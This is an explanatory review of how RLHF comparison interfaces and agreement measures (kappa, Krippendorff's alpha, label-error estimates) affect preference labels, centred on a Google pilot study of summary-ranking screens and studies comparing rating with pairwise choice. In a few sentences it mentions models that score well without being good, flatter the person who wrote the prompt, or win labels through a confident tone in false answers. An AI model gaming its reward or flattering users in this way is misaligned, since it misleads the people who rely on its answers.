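# Annotation interface design and inter-annotator agreement in pairwise preference labelling for RLHF

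## What a comparison interface contains and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. An annotator reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and records which is better; this record is called a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels, fit a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

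A comparison interface is the screen on which annotators read the outputs and enter their choice. Two annotators who see the same pair often choose differently, perhaps because the outputs are close in quality or because the annotators want different things from an answer. The interface may also affect their choices through the position of the outputs, the wording of the question or the number of options offered. The usual measure of such effects is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes to a screen alter what its users do.

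### How preference labels train a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers written by people. They then ask annotators to compare outputs, and use the labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise that number, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation, and strong optimisation can produce outputs that score well without being good. The middle stage uses comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to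 write an ideal one.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and outputs A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, by minimising −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the labelled pairs. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same formula but trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

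The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Adding ten points to every output's reward would leave every probability unchanged, so the labels carry no information about absolute quality. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may well be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one shown.

The formula allows only a restricted kind of disagreement because it contains one reward function for everybody. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which real preferences violate the model. People's choices can run in cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different attribute decides each comparison, and annotators can differ from one another. The paper cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot recover the mix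 of preferences in a varied group of annotators, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Asking annotators to compare pairs rather than rank several outputs can therefore limit what researchers can later learn from the labels.

### The parts of a labelling screen

Liu and colleagues take an example pair from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One output is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The person in the dataset preferred the longer answer. Suppose a developer now shows the same pair to a new annotator.

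The interface shows the annotator a prompt and the outputs to judge. The designer can show a single question or the whole conversation that led up to it. Lambert reproduces an interface from early RLHF work at the AI company Anthropic, in which the annotator talks to the model and picks between two candidate replies, so the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Lambert mentions an open question about whether somebody else should do the judging, so that the labels do not reward a model for flattering the person who wrote the prompt.

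Layout is how that material is arranged, whether side by side, one above the other, or on successive screens. It determines which output the annotator sees first and how much of each is visible without scrolling. A bare name is fully visible in any layout, but the Ramaphosa answer might require scrolling in some.

The elicitation question is the question the annotator answers about the two responses. "Which response is more accurate?" favours the Ramaphosa response, and "Which response is more concise?" favours the Zuma response. "Which response is better?" leaves each annotator to decide how much accuracy and brevity should count, and two careful people can weigh them differently.

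The response format determines how annotators can answer. A forced choice allows only A or B. Arena, a public site where users compare language models, also allows a tie. A strength scale records how much better one output is. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so does not allow a tie. Annotators may instead rank several outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers often convert such rankings into pairwise labels, so that one ranking of four outputs becomes six pairs. In pointwise rating, the annotator scores each output separately rather than comparing them, though a developer can create a comparison afterwards by pairing a high-scoring output with a lower-scoring one.

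Much of this extra detail never reaches the reward model. Lambert reports that Anthropic, like others, reduced its eight-point scale to a binary signal before training. When ratings are reduced this way, a strength scale affects the reward model only if using the scale changes which response annotators choose.

Instructions explain how to apply the question. Lambert describes them as long documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the data's buyer and supplier agree on before work starts. For the South African pair, the instructions might specify whether advice to check a recent source counts as helpful or as padding. Interaction tools cover whatever else the annotator can do on the screen. Anthropic's interface had room for notes and for an overall rating of the conversation. For this pair, a search box would let an annotator look up who holds the office.

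The parts of an annotation interface are hard to change one at a time. A team that switches from pointwise rating to side-by-side choice changes the layout, the question and the response format together, so any difference in agreement could come from any of the three.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, or observed agreement:

Aₒ = (items to which both annotators gave the same label) / (all items).

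With more than two annotators, the standard extension is to measure the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three people label an item and split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the item scores one third. Not all reports use this definition, and the alternatives can produce very different figures for the same labels. For example, if three annotators make forced choices with 72% pairwise agreement, they are unanimous on 58% of items, and an individual label matches the majority 86% of the time.

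Percent agreement also includes agreement by luck. Two people who click at random will match on half the items when there are two options and on a fifth when there are five. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of these measures, conclude that raw percentages are not comparable across studies, both because the number of categories differs and because annotators may use some categories far more than others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

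κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each option, the share of items to which the first annotator gave it is multiplied by the share to which the second annotator gave it, and Aₑ is the sum of these products. The numerator of kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

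Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of items. With two equally used options, the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.44. With five equally used options, Aₑ is 0.2, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.65.

| Equally used options | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
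| 3 | 72% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 72% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 72% | 12.5% | 0.68 |

Agreement of 55% on a five-point scale gives the same kappa as 72% on a forced choice. If a team replaced a forced choice with a five-point scale and agreement fell from 72% to 60%, it might conclude that the new interface had confused its annotators, even though kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.50.

Uneven use of the options matters just as much. Artstein and Poesio describe two annotators who both put 95% of items in one category. Chance alone would make them agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. In preference data, the share of labels in each category depends on how the analyst codes them. If the interface shuffles the positions of the outputs, "left" and "right" each win about half the time, and 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. But suppose that every pair sets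 a strong model against a weak one, that both annotators choose the strong model 80% of the time, and that the analyst codes the same labels by winning model. Chance agreement then rises to 68%, and kappa drops to about 0.13.

Kappa does not make different response formats fully comparable either. If annotators each pick the right category 85% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the others, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.66 with five. Kappa is higher with five categories because less agreement is expected by chance, even though the annotators are equally accurate. The cleanest way to compare two interfaces is probably to reduce both sets of answers to the same categories before computing agreement, though this still requires deciding how to treat ties.

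Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which suits a forced choice but not a strength scale, where "A much better" is closer to "A slightly better" than to "B much better". Weighted kappa assigns a distance to each pair of answers, with zero for identical answers, and equals one minus the ratio of the average observed distance to the average distance expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates the distance expected by chance from the pooled answers of all annotators, whereas weighted kappa uses each annotator's own distribution of answers. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which makes it convenient when a large workforce has labelled overlapping subsets of the data. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with two annotators and three categories, plain kappa is 0.801, while weighted kappa and alpha are both 0.816.

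The choice of distances can matter much more, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different values on the same data. On an eight-point preference scale without a midpoint, answers of 4 and 5 are one step apart but favour opposite outputs, while answers of 1 and 4 are three steps apart but favour the same output. If the developer is going to reduce the scale to a binary label, a weighted measure with evenly spaced distances penalises the disagreement between 1 and 4 more heavily than the one between 4 and 5, even though only the second changes the label.

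### From agreement to label error

When two annotators disagree on a forced choice, at least one of them has given a wrong label, provided that a correct label exists. This allows an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Let each annotator match the correct label with probability q. Both are right with probability q², and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

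P(agreement) = q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.72 and solving gives q = (1 + √0.44) / 2, or about 0.83, so roughly one label in six is wrong. The 0.44 under the root is the kappa from the worked example, since kappa equals (2q − 1)² for two balanced options. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) gives a kappa of 0.67 as the customary threshold of acceptability in computational linguistics. By the same calculation, that corresponds to about one wrong label in eleven.

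In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026) develop this reasoning for any number of categories and state their assumptions explicitly. The central assumption is that two annotators' errors are independent once the correct label is fixed. They also assume that all annotators have the same error rates, that mistaking one category for another is as likely as the reverse, and that the frequencies of the true categories are known.

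Independence is the doubtful assumption for preference labels. If both annotators favour the same superficial feature, they will agree on the same mistakes, and the true error rate will be higher than one in six. Differences in accuracy between annotators matter less. If one annotator were always right, the other would have to be right 72% of the time, and the average error rate would be 14%.

Uneven difficulty is a more serious problem. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model it by dividing items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. Under this model, with balanced categories, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Agreement of 72% then means that 44% of the pairs are easy and 56% are coin flips. If the hard pairs do have a correct answer, a single label is wrong 28% of the time, well above the 17% that the simple derivation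 gives. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate from 17% to under 8% if errors fall evenly over all pairs. If errors fall only on coin-flip pairs, the rate stays at 28%, because the majority of three coin flips is still random. Real preference data presumably lie somewhere between the two models, with pairs of every degree of difficulty, so 17% is a fairly optimistic estimate of the error rate at 72% agreement.

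Annotators may also disagree without any label being wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator sometimes chooses the output with the lower reward, and does so more often when the rewards are close. If every pair had a reward gap of 1.6 points, independent annotators would choose the higher-reward output 83% of the time and agree on 72% of pairs. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether annotators were careless or many pairs had similar rewards.

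The harm that wrong labels do to the reward model also depends on where they fall. Evenly spread errors shrink the reward gaps between outputs. If careful annotators would prefer A to B 90% of the time, flipping one label in six at random lowers that to about 77%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 points to 1.2. The outputs keep their order, and more data can recover some of the lost precision. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random draws from the Bradley-Terry model reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, twice the rate derived above. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend emerges cleanly. This is reassuring about random noise, but the simulation did not include annotators with shared habits. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that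 hard items tend to cluster, because certain combinations of features make an item hard, and that a model can learn the pattern in the errors. They report that, for at least one learning algorithm, no amount of extra data is guaranteed to reduce the resulting bias.

Agreement between annotators is easy to confuse with test-retest agreement and validity. Test-retest agreement is how often the same annotator gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. It can be low even among conscientious people. When Beigman Klebanov and Beigman asked annotators of metaphors to revisit their work after four to eight weeks, the annotators retracted some of their own markings. An annotator can also be perfectly consistent over time and still disagree with everyone else. Validity is whether the label measures what it is meant to measure, and neither form of agreement establishes it. Artstein and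 Poesio treat agreement as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about preference labels, that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a false answer. An interface that made confidence easier to notice and accuracy harder to check might therefore increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

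## A pilot study of two interfaces for comparing summaries

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) measured how agreement among a team of annotators at Google changed when the team moved to a new comparison interface. They did this partly because they thought earlier RLHF papers gave too little information about their interfaces. Agreement fell, although they had expected the new interface to help. The annotators' task changed along with the interface, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

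### The annotators, the articles and the two screens

Six in-house annotators took part. All had judged summaries for at least six months, and Google paid them by the day so that they had no reason to rush. Five were graduates. One was a native English speaker, and the other five rated their English as advanced. Carelessness is therefore less likely to cause disagreement here than among anonymous crowd workers.

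The annotators saw five summaries of each web article, some written by language models and some by people. Gooding and colleagues name three models, the smallest with 500 million parameters, but also write that every model in the study had about 27 million, so it is unclear how close in quality the summaries were. There were two batches of 500 articles, apparently one for each interface. Three annotators labelled every article, giving 1,500 annotations per interface.

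The old interface asked for the best summary of the five. After annotators had used it for six months, the researchers interviewed them about what made it tiresome. The new interface addressed two complaints by making the text easier to read and adding a highlighter. Clicking a word in the article or a summary highlighted every occurrence of it, so annotators could quickly see which summaries mentioned a particular name or topic. The researchers also changed the question, asking annotators to rank the top n summaries and letting each annotator choose n.

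Developers can derive pairwise labels from both tasks, although neither is a pairwise comparison. Picking the best of five summaries gives four labels, because the chosen summary beats each of the others. An ordered list of the top n fixes the order of 10 − (5 − n)(4 − n)/2 pairs, so a top-two list gives seven labels and a top-three list gives nine. Gooding and colleagues measured agreement only on the top choice. Two annotators whose full rankings differed only in the order of the first two summaries would agree on nine of the ten pairs but still count as disagreeing. The study therefore does not directly estimate how reliable the pairwise labels from either interface would be.

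### The fall in agreement

Gooding and colleagues calculated kappa for each of the fifteen pairs of annotators. They report an average of 0.59 for the old interface and 0.46 for the new one, but the values in their table average 0.57 and 0.44. Perhaps they gave more weight to pairs who shared more articles, though they do not mention doing so. Either way, the average is 0.13 lower for the new interface. They also report 0.36 as the lowest value for the old interface, although the table contains a 0.34. If annotators spread their choices evenly over the five summaries, the recomputed averages mean that two annotators picked the same top summary about 66% of the time on the old interface and 55% on the new one.

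The table below gives each annotator's average kappa with the other five.

| Annotator | Old interface | New interface | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.62 | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| A2 | 0.59 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| A3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| A4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| A5 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| A6 | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| All fifteen pairs | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.13 |

Eleven of the fifteen pairs agreed less on the new interface. To judge whether chance could produce such changes, one can use a common approximation for the standard error of kappa, which appears in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a paper on hearing tests for infants:

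SE = √( Aₒ(1 − Aₒ) / (n(1 − Aₑ)²) ).

Here n is the number of items that both annotators labelled. If the team divided the work evenly, each pair of annotators shared about 100 articles per interface. With chance agreement of 20%, the 95% margin is about ±0.12 for one pair's kappa and about ±0.17 for the change between interfaces. Eight of the falls exceed the margin on the change, a ninth is borderline, and none of the four rises reaches it. So agreement really was lower in the second set of labels.

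Agreement may have recovered with practice, but the evidence is thin. Average kappa over the last 100 annotations on the new interface was 0.52, which Gooding and colleagues call encouraging. If they counted single labels, the last 100 cover only about 33 articles. If they counted articles, the margin of error is still at least ±0.07, larger than the gain from 0.46 to 0.52. Those last articles may also have been easier than the earlier ones.

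Labelling took longer on the new interface, even after the researchers adjusted for text length, and the times varied more. They show this only in a histogram, without averages. They attribute the extra time to the more demanding task, and the wider spread to unfamiliarity and uneven use of the highlighter.

### How annotators used the highlighter

The six annotators highlighted 1,836 words in total, or slightly more than one per annotation. A5 highlighted 509 and A3 highlighted none, but all six called the feature useful in written feedback. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators felt they had to praise a tool their employer had built. An earlier experiment makes this plausible. For *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues interviewed 450 people in Bangalore and found that respondents were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer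 a device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. The record of clicks is better evidence of usefulness than the feedback, but it cannot show whether highlighting improved anyone's judgement.

Nouns made up 64% of the highlighted words, and annotators tended to highlight words that occurred often in the article. This suggests they were checking whether a summary covered the article's main subjects. There was little sign that the highlighter led annotators to check the same things, which might have raised agreement. On 71 shared articles, the words highlighted by both of the two most active users, A5 and A6, made up 22% of A5's total and 56% of A6's.

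A3, the only annotator who never used the highlighter, was also the only one whose average agreement did not fall. Average agreement went from 0.44 to 0.46 across the five pairs that include A3, and fell from 0.63 to 0.43 across the other ten. The highlighter may have caused the fall, but this pattern does not establish that it did.

This comparison proves little, because A3 also started with the lowest agreement. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an article for epidemiologists, describes how unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average. Part of A3's low starting figure probably came from the particular articles in the first batch, or from a passing habit, and would have disappeared with any new batch. The small rise could therefore mask a real loss. Random variation between articles probably does not explain all of A3's low start, since the margin on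 an average of five pairs is only about ±0.06. But A3 may have differed from the others in many ways besides ignoring the highlighter, and one person's results are not enough to separate the effects of those differences.

Two other patterns in the table are also evidence against the highlighter being the main cause. A3's five partners all seem to have used it, so if highlighting had made their choices more erratic, they should have agreed less with A3 as well as with each other. Among the annotators who used the highlighter, A5 highlighted the most words and lost the least agreement. With six people, this evidence is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the redesign had an effect, since even A3 had to read the articles in the new layout.

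### What else changed between the two conditions

The difference in task is an obvious alternative explanation. Gooding and colleagues point out that choosing and ordering several summaries is more demanding than picking one. They also note that annotators must pick a favourite in both tasks, so a large drop in agreement about the favourite raises doubts about how stable these judgements are. Ranking could change which summary an annotator prefers. An annotator looking for one winner might stop at the first summary that seems clearly good, whereas one ordering three must compare them more closely and may notice faults in that summary.

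The annotators were also less familiar with the new interface. They had used the old one for six months and may have developed shared habits for close calls, such as preferring the shorter of two accurate summaries. If familiarity explains the fall, the old interface's advantage should shrink with practice, and the figure of 0.52 is consistent with that.

The articles and summaries also differed, and their difficulty can greatly affect agreement. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two pairs of summaries from a 2020 dataset by Stiennon and colleagues. Twenty-two annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. In the same dataset, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest kind of comparison and about 80% of the easiest. For a forced choice with evenly used options, those rates correspond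 to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60. This difference is more than twice the fall in the pilot, even though the interface did not change. The two batches in the pilot probably did not differ that much, but Gooding and colleagues report no check that they were equally difficult.

Agreement can also drift when the task and the tool stay the same. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches of 500. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats all categories as equally likely by chance. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and from 0.82 to 0.64 between the fourth and fifth batches alone. If the team had introduced a new interface between those two batches, it would have appeared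 to reduce agreement.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. They suggest that university deadlines spread out the work in later batches. The high agreement within a minute might also mean that the annotators were sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. Whatever the reason, a comparison of interfaces needs to use the same working schedule and the same documents for each interface.

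### An experiment that would separate task from tool

The pilot compared picking the best summary on a plain screen with ranking the top n on a screen with the highlighter. Because both the task and the screen changed, it could not separate their effects. Gooding and colleagues planned further experiments that would control for the task. A suitable design would test both tasks on both screens, giving four conditions.

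Annotators should not label the same article four times, because they would remember their earlier choices. Instead, four groups of three annotators could work through the same 500 articles in the same order, with each group using a different condition for each quarter of the set:

| Group | Articles 1–125 | Articles 126–250 | Articles 251–375 | Articles 376–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best, plain | Best, highlighter | Ranked, highlighter | Ranked, plain |
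| 2 | Best, highlighter | Ranked, plain | Best, plain | Ranked, highlighter |
| 3 | Ranked, plain | Ranked, highlighter | Best, highlighter | Best, plain |
| 4 | Ranked, highlighter | Best, plain | Ranked, plain | Best, highlighter |

Every article then appears in all four conditions, and every group uses all four. Each condition comes first, second, third and last once, and follows each of the others once, so fatigue and practice affect all four about equally. Twelve people would each label 500 articles, the average workload in the pilot. Each condition would produce 1,500 annotations, as many as each interface produced in the pilot.

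If the highlighter lowers agreement, kappa on the top choice should be lower with it under both tasks. If ranking lowers agreement, kappa should be lower for ranking with or without the highlighter. Kappa might also fall only when the two are combined, perhaps because annotators cannot keep a ranking in mind while they check individual words. All four conditions should use the same layout to isolate the effect of the highlighter, because the pilot's new interface also changed how readable the text was.

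*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on clinical trials for pain in rheumatic diseases, explains that when each participant goes through every condition, participants serve as their own controls and regression to the mean should affect all conditions similarly. It also warns that such designs work less well when a treatment has lasting effects. That applies here, since annotators who have learned to rank may keep comparing all five summaries when asked only for the best. Balancing the order of conditions spreads this effect across them but does not remove it. The annotators should also be new to both interfaces and practise each condition first, because balancing the order cannot correct for six months of prior experience with one interface.

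Ranking two outputs is the same as choosing between them, so to adapt the experiment to pairwise labels, the researcher would have to vary something else about the task, such as whether annotators make a forced choice or use a strength scale.

### Changes of choice as a sign of uncertainty

The new interface also recorded what annotators did before submitting an answer, including how often they changed their top choice. Gooding and colleagues tested whether these changes were related to agreement. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each annotator and each item its own baseline, so that one indecisive person or one difficult article could not account for the whole relationship. They found a statistically significant relationship but don't report its size or direction. They interpret frequent changes as uncertainty, which implies that more changes went with less agreement.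 They also call changes of choice a reliable indicator, which is a strong claim to base on a significance test with six annotators.

A larger study of actual pairwise labels found something similar. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses to three annotators and asked which response was more helpful. The text was blurred until the annotator moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could track reading order. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed.

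However, De Langis and colleagues found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. People most often re-read the response they went on to choose, which looks more like a final check than indecision. A useful record of behaviour would therefore need to distinguish a single return from repeated switching. In the pilot, some changes of top choice may likewise have been ordinary editing as annotators built their rankings. The blurred text also made reading unnatural, and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

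Labelling time is a less dependable signal. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational scoring with three annotators per decision, split decisions took longer than unanimous ones, and the correlation between disagreement and response time was 0.32. But Abdulmumin and colleagues found that their annotators labelled tweets at almost the same speed whether they agreed or disagreed. The pilot's longer labelling times could reflect harder decisions, but entering several choices instead of one would also take longer.

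If the link between changes of choice and disagreement holds up, developers who cannot afford several labels for every item could request a second label only where the first annotator changed their choice. Gooding and colleagues did not test whether changes of choice predict disagreement on new articles, so the value of this rule is unknown.

### Later work

Gooding and colleagues planned two further studies: the experiment that would control for the task, and a longer study of whether agreement improves with experience. Neither seems to have appeared. Later in 2023, Gooding and Mansoor cited the pilot once, for the point that interfaces can influence agreement, but their paper is about how the level of agreement in a dataset affects the reward model trained on it.

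Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data. One contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, one those with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set clearly produced the worst. When they used the reward models to train a summariser, the balanced set again produced the best word overlap with reference summaries, and the low-agreement set the worst.

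Agreement also affected which qualities a reward model captured. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model matched the experts best on factual consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the balanced model. The balanced model did better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). Gooding and Mansoor argue that a model trained only on high-agreement comparisons, which tend to have an obvious winner, may learn superficial features.

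These results do not justify using an interface that lowers agreement. Gooding and Mansoor selected comparisons by how much people agreed on them, whereas a confusing interface would add errors to easy and hard comparisons alike. Also, relatively few comparisons had several labels, so their random sample closely resembled the balanced one, and the advantage of deliberately including a range of agreement remains uncertain.

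## Controlled comparisons of scoring, side-by-side choice and ranking

The pilot changed the task and the screen together. To study the task more cleanly, researchers have asked people to judge the same translations, paintings or chatbot responses in two formats, once by scoring them one at a time and once by comparing them, and measured agreement in each. To make the formats comparable, they convert each person's scores for two outputs into a preference for the one with the better score, or a tie if the scores are equal. Direct choices usually produce slightly higher agreement than these derived preferences, though the gain is smaller than the studies' headline results suggest.

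### Marking errors in one translation or in two

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations of news, using 377 segments from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German, each one or more sentences long. In the pointwise task, the translator saw one translation, highlighted each error and gave it a category and a severity. In side-by-side error marking, the translator did the same for two translations on one screen. In side-by-side choice, the translator only said which translation was better and by how much, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. For each document, the same three translators judged all the translations in all three tasks.

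A marked major error usually takes five points off a translation's score, a minor error takes off one, and a minor punctuation error takes off 0.1. The translation that loses fewer points is labelled better. Song and colleagues then computed Krippendorff's alpha on three labels: first better, second better, or tie.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, errors marked | 0.22 | 0.23 |
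| Two translations, errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Two translations, choice only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was higher side by side in all four comparisons, but only one gain was large. In the task closest to RLHF labelling, choice without error marking, agreement rose by 0.02 in one language pair and by less than 0.01 in the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that neither side-by-side task significantly increased agreement among these experts. They also excluded all segments judged by one Chinese-English translator, 157 of the 377, because the translator had marked far more errors than the others in the side-by-side task. Excluding someone for unusual behaviour in one format could inflate measured agreement in that format.

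Timing also complicates the comparison, because the translators did the pointwise labelling in 2023 and the side-by-side labelling in 2024. By then they had already judged the same translations and had another year of practice.

Song and colleagues offer two explanations for why error marking helped more than choice alone. Marking errors makes the reasons for a decision explicit, and choosing without marks forces the translator to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. The results by length fit the second explanation. On the shortest third of segments, side-by-side choice had an alpha of about 0.30 in both language pairs, against roughly 0.2 for pointwise marking. On the longest third the advantage disappeared, with alphas of 0.21 against 0.20 for Chinese to English and 0.16 against 0.23 for English to German. The longest English-to-German segments averaged about 130 English source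 words, and many chatbot responses are longer.

### What "38.5% more consistent" measures

Song and colleagues found that translators marked errors more consistently in the side-by-side task than in the pointwise task. Two translations of one sentence often share a phrase, and if that phrase contains an error, a translator should mark it in both. The researchers aligned the words of the two translations to find shared text, then counted how often a translator who had marked an error there in one translation also marked it in the other. For Chinese to English, translators did so for 27% of these errors in the pointwise task and 68% side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%.

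The average gain is 38.5 percentage points in the abstract and 38.05 in the body of the paper. The measure compares each translator's marks with that translator's other marks, so the gain is not in agreement between annotators.

Inconsistent marking can nevertheless affect the preference derived from the marks. If a translator marks a shared major error in both translations, each loses five points and the difference between them does not change. If the translator marks it in only one, that translation falls five points behind even though both contain the error. Because a single stray comma is enough to break a tie, slips like this probably explain why ties were rare in the pointwise task, at about 7% of comparisons, against 12% to 17% for side-by-side error marking.

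Consistency also rose by about 19.5 points for pairs of translations that never appeared on the same screen. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' overall standards. An extra year of experience, or memory of the same articles, could also have raised consistency. If the pairs shown together gained just as much from these same causes, seeing both translations at once accounts for only about half of their 38-point gain.

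### Experts judging paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in a study of Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories of painting, judged 150 works on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, choosing one painting or a tie.

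Zhao and colleagues used each expert's answers to rank the 50 paintings in a category, then correlated that ranking with the whole panel's. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 across experts for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. These figures overstate the advantage of a single comparison over a single rating. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating from that expert on each quality, so errors in the comparisons had far more chance to cancel out. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took 7.

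For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues also derived preferences from the ratings for the same 612 pairs and computed Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for derived preferences. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in the direct comparisons and on 29% in the derived preferences. Some of this gap may come from the order of the tasks, since every expert had studied and scored the paintings before comparing them.

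One expert never used the tie option, while another used it for 25.7% of pairs. Experts who used it more agreed less with the panel, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties obscure genuine differences in quality. The lower agreement could also result from how the ranking is computed. A tie pulls two paintings together in the ranking, so an expert who often chooses it will have a less distinct ranking even if their other choices are sound. The correlation therefore does not show that experts who often chose ties were worse judges, and if the option were removed, the choices they made in place of ties would not necessarily be reliable.

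### The same test on chatbot responses

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the comparison closest to RLHF. The study used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students took part, and two judged each pair. Each student rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, compared the same responses in pairs. In the paired comparisons, students chose A, B or no preference and recorded the size of the difference. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

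Weighted kappa was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings. With 720 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is roughly ±0.06, so the gap is not evidence of a real difference. Students gave the same label on 59% of pairs when choosing directly and 54% when rating. But they also chose opposite responses more often when choosing directly (19% of pairs, compared with 14% when rating), because fewer of their disagreements involved a tie.

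The next table puts the three studies together, counting only choices made without error marking.

| Study | Items | Agreement from separate scores | Agreement from direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Chinese-English translations | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | English-German translations | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 |
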